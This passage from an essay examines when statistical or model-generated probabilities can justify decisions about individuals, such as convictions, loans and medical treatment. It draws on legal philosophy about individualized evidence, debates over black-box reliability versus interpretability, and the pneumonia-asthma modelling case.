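A more basic objection is that even a correct probability can be the wrong kind of evidence against an individual. In one kind of example philosophers discuss, 95 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and the other five refuse to join in. A film shows how many took part but no faces, so the probability of guilt is 95% for each prisoner. If a court convicts everyone whose guilt is at least 90% probable, it will convict all 100, including the five who refused.

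Most people think the court should not convict a prisoner on this evidence. Yet they may accept a conviction based on identification by a witness who is right 95% of the time, in a case where half the prisoners took part. Her identification also makes guilt 95% probable, so the probability can't explain why people judge the two cases differently.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a finding against a defendant requires evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. Her main example was a taxi accident in a town where one company runs 60% of the cabs, but the requirement also applies to the prison case. A witness's testimony has that connection if she names a prisoner because she saw him hit the guard. The count of 95 lacks it, because the count would be the same whichever prisoners it included.

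In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) call evidence sensitive if it would have been different had the defendant been innocent. If one of the 95 attackers had stayed out, the count would have fallen to 94 and the probability to 94%, still enough for the court to convict him. But the witness would probably not have named him.

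Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, especially if it made verdicts less accurate. They connect it to incentives instead:

| Evidence | Chance of conviction if he attacks | Chance of conviction if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Count of attackers | 100% | 100% |
| Witness who is right 95% of the time | 95% | 5% |

A prisoner who expects the court to use the count has no legal reason to refuse, since he will be convicted either way. If the court relies on the witness instead, refusing lowers his risk of conviction by 90 percentage points.

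Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence depends on generalisations, and Frederick Schauer argued along these lines in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We trust the witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is also a statistic about a class. Refusing to use statistics can also lead to more wrongful convictions. If the witness were right only 80% of the time and half the prisoners had taken part, 20 of every 100 people convicted on her testimony would be innocent, compared with five of every 100 when the court relies on the count. Statistics can therefore be more accurate than testimony, but this does not restore the prisoner's incentive to refuse.

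The objection applies to some model outputs more than others. A tumour helps produce the image a classifier analyses, so a high probability of cancer can rest on evidence about that patient in Thomson's sense. The face-recognition matches behind the wrongful arrests described earlier were also based on an individual's photograph, but they were not sensitive, because an innocent man who resembles the thief gets the same score whether or not he was in the shop.

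Refusing someone a loan needs less justification than convicting them, because the refusal is based on a prediction, not a finding of wrongdoing. The point about incentives still applies, since an applicant can improve her chances under model A by reducing her debt, but nothing she does with her money affects her chances under model B.

Renée Jorgensen (2022), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, accepts police use of statistical predictions about individuals only if people can anticipate which variables the authorities will use and avoid them through their own choices. She derives this condition from the right to be treated as an individual, which she understands as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. A confidence score does not reveal the variables, so nobody could use it to check whether this condition holds.

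### Can reliability replace an explanation?

Doctors regularly use treatments that nobody fully understands. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London argues that where medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it produces its results. A convincing theory may also be wrong, so demanding one could lead doctors to prefer a worse system.

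In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the software, checks on whether its results are robust, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A single confidence value provides none of this evidence, but the MASAI trial of breast screening is strong evidence for the procedure it tested.

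Durán and Jongsma also argue that trustworthy results are necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action, because someone still has to decide what is desirable for the patient. For example, a model may reliably predict that an operation offers the best chance of survival, but the patient may still prefer a treatment with fewer side effects.

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that explanations built afterwards for a black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. If a simple substitute agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the other 10%, and a person given an explanation can't tell whether it is accurate in her case. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow how they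 reach each prediction.

Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate, particularly for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or income. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses far more information.

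A well-known medical case supports her concern about hidden errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models from the 1990s that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. A rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care, but a hospital that used the prediction to send those patients home would have endangered them. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might contain similar patterns that they could not see.

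Calibration would not have revealed the fault, because the predictions matched the recorded deaths. A supporter of London's view can answer that the researchers tested whether the model predicted deaths under existing care, when they should have tested whether patients do better when doctors use it to decide whom to admit. A trial of that use could detect the problem, but at some risk to the patients in it. The researchers found it beforehand by reading the rules. Interpretability is therefore valuable even to someone who cares only about patients' outcomes.

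An interpretable model can still be inaccurate or unfair. Rudin's rules are easy to read, but they conflict with Jorgensen's condition because a 19-year-old man can't avoid being that age. He can at least identify the rule and object to it. Interpretable models are also harder to build for images, where the inputs are millions of pixels, and it is less clear that they can match the best black-box models on such inputs.

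### The same score for different purposes

London, and Durán and Jongsma, are mainly concerned with whether doctors may rely on a system's results when they care for patients. The arguments about statistical evidence concern findings against people, and the credit rules protect people who want to contest a refusal. What a score can justify therefore depends on how an institution uses it:

| Purpose | What evidence of reliability can justify | What else people need |
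|---|---|---|
| Choosing a screening or treatment procedure | Using the procedure for patients like those in the tests | A decision that respects the patient's wishes |
| Refusing credit | Using the model to estimate the risk of default | The actual reasons, and a way to contest them |
| Finding that someone committed a crime | Using the output as a lead for an investigation | Evidence connected to what that person did |
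| Investigating a single error | An estimate of how often such errors occur | The inputs, the model version and a record of who decided |

The same medical model can fall under more than one row. Suppose it estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of benefiting from an operation, and trials have shown that such estimates are accurate. She and her doctor can reasonably use the figure when they weigh the risks, even if nobody can explain it. If her insurer uses the same 20% to refuse payment, she needs to know which facts lowered the estimate, because one of them may be an error, such as a heart condition that belongs in another patient's record.
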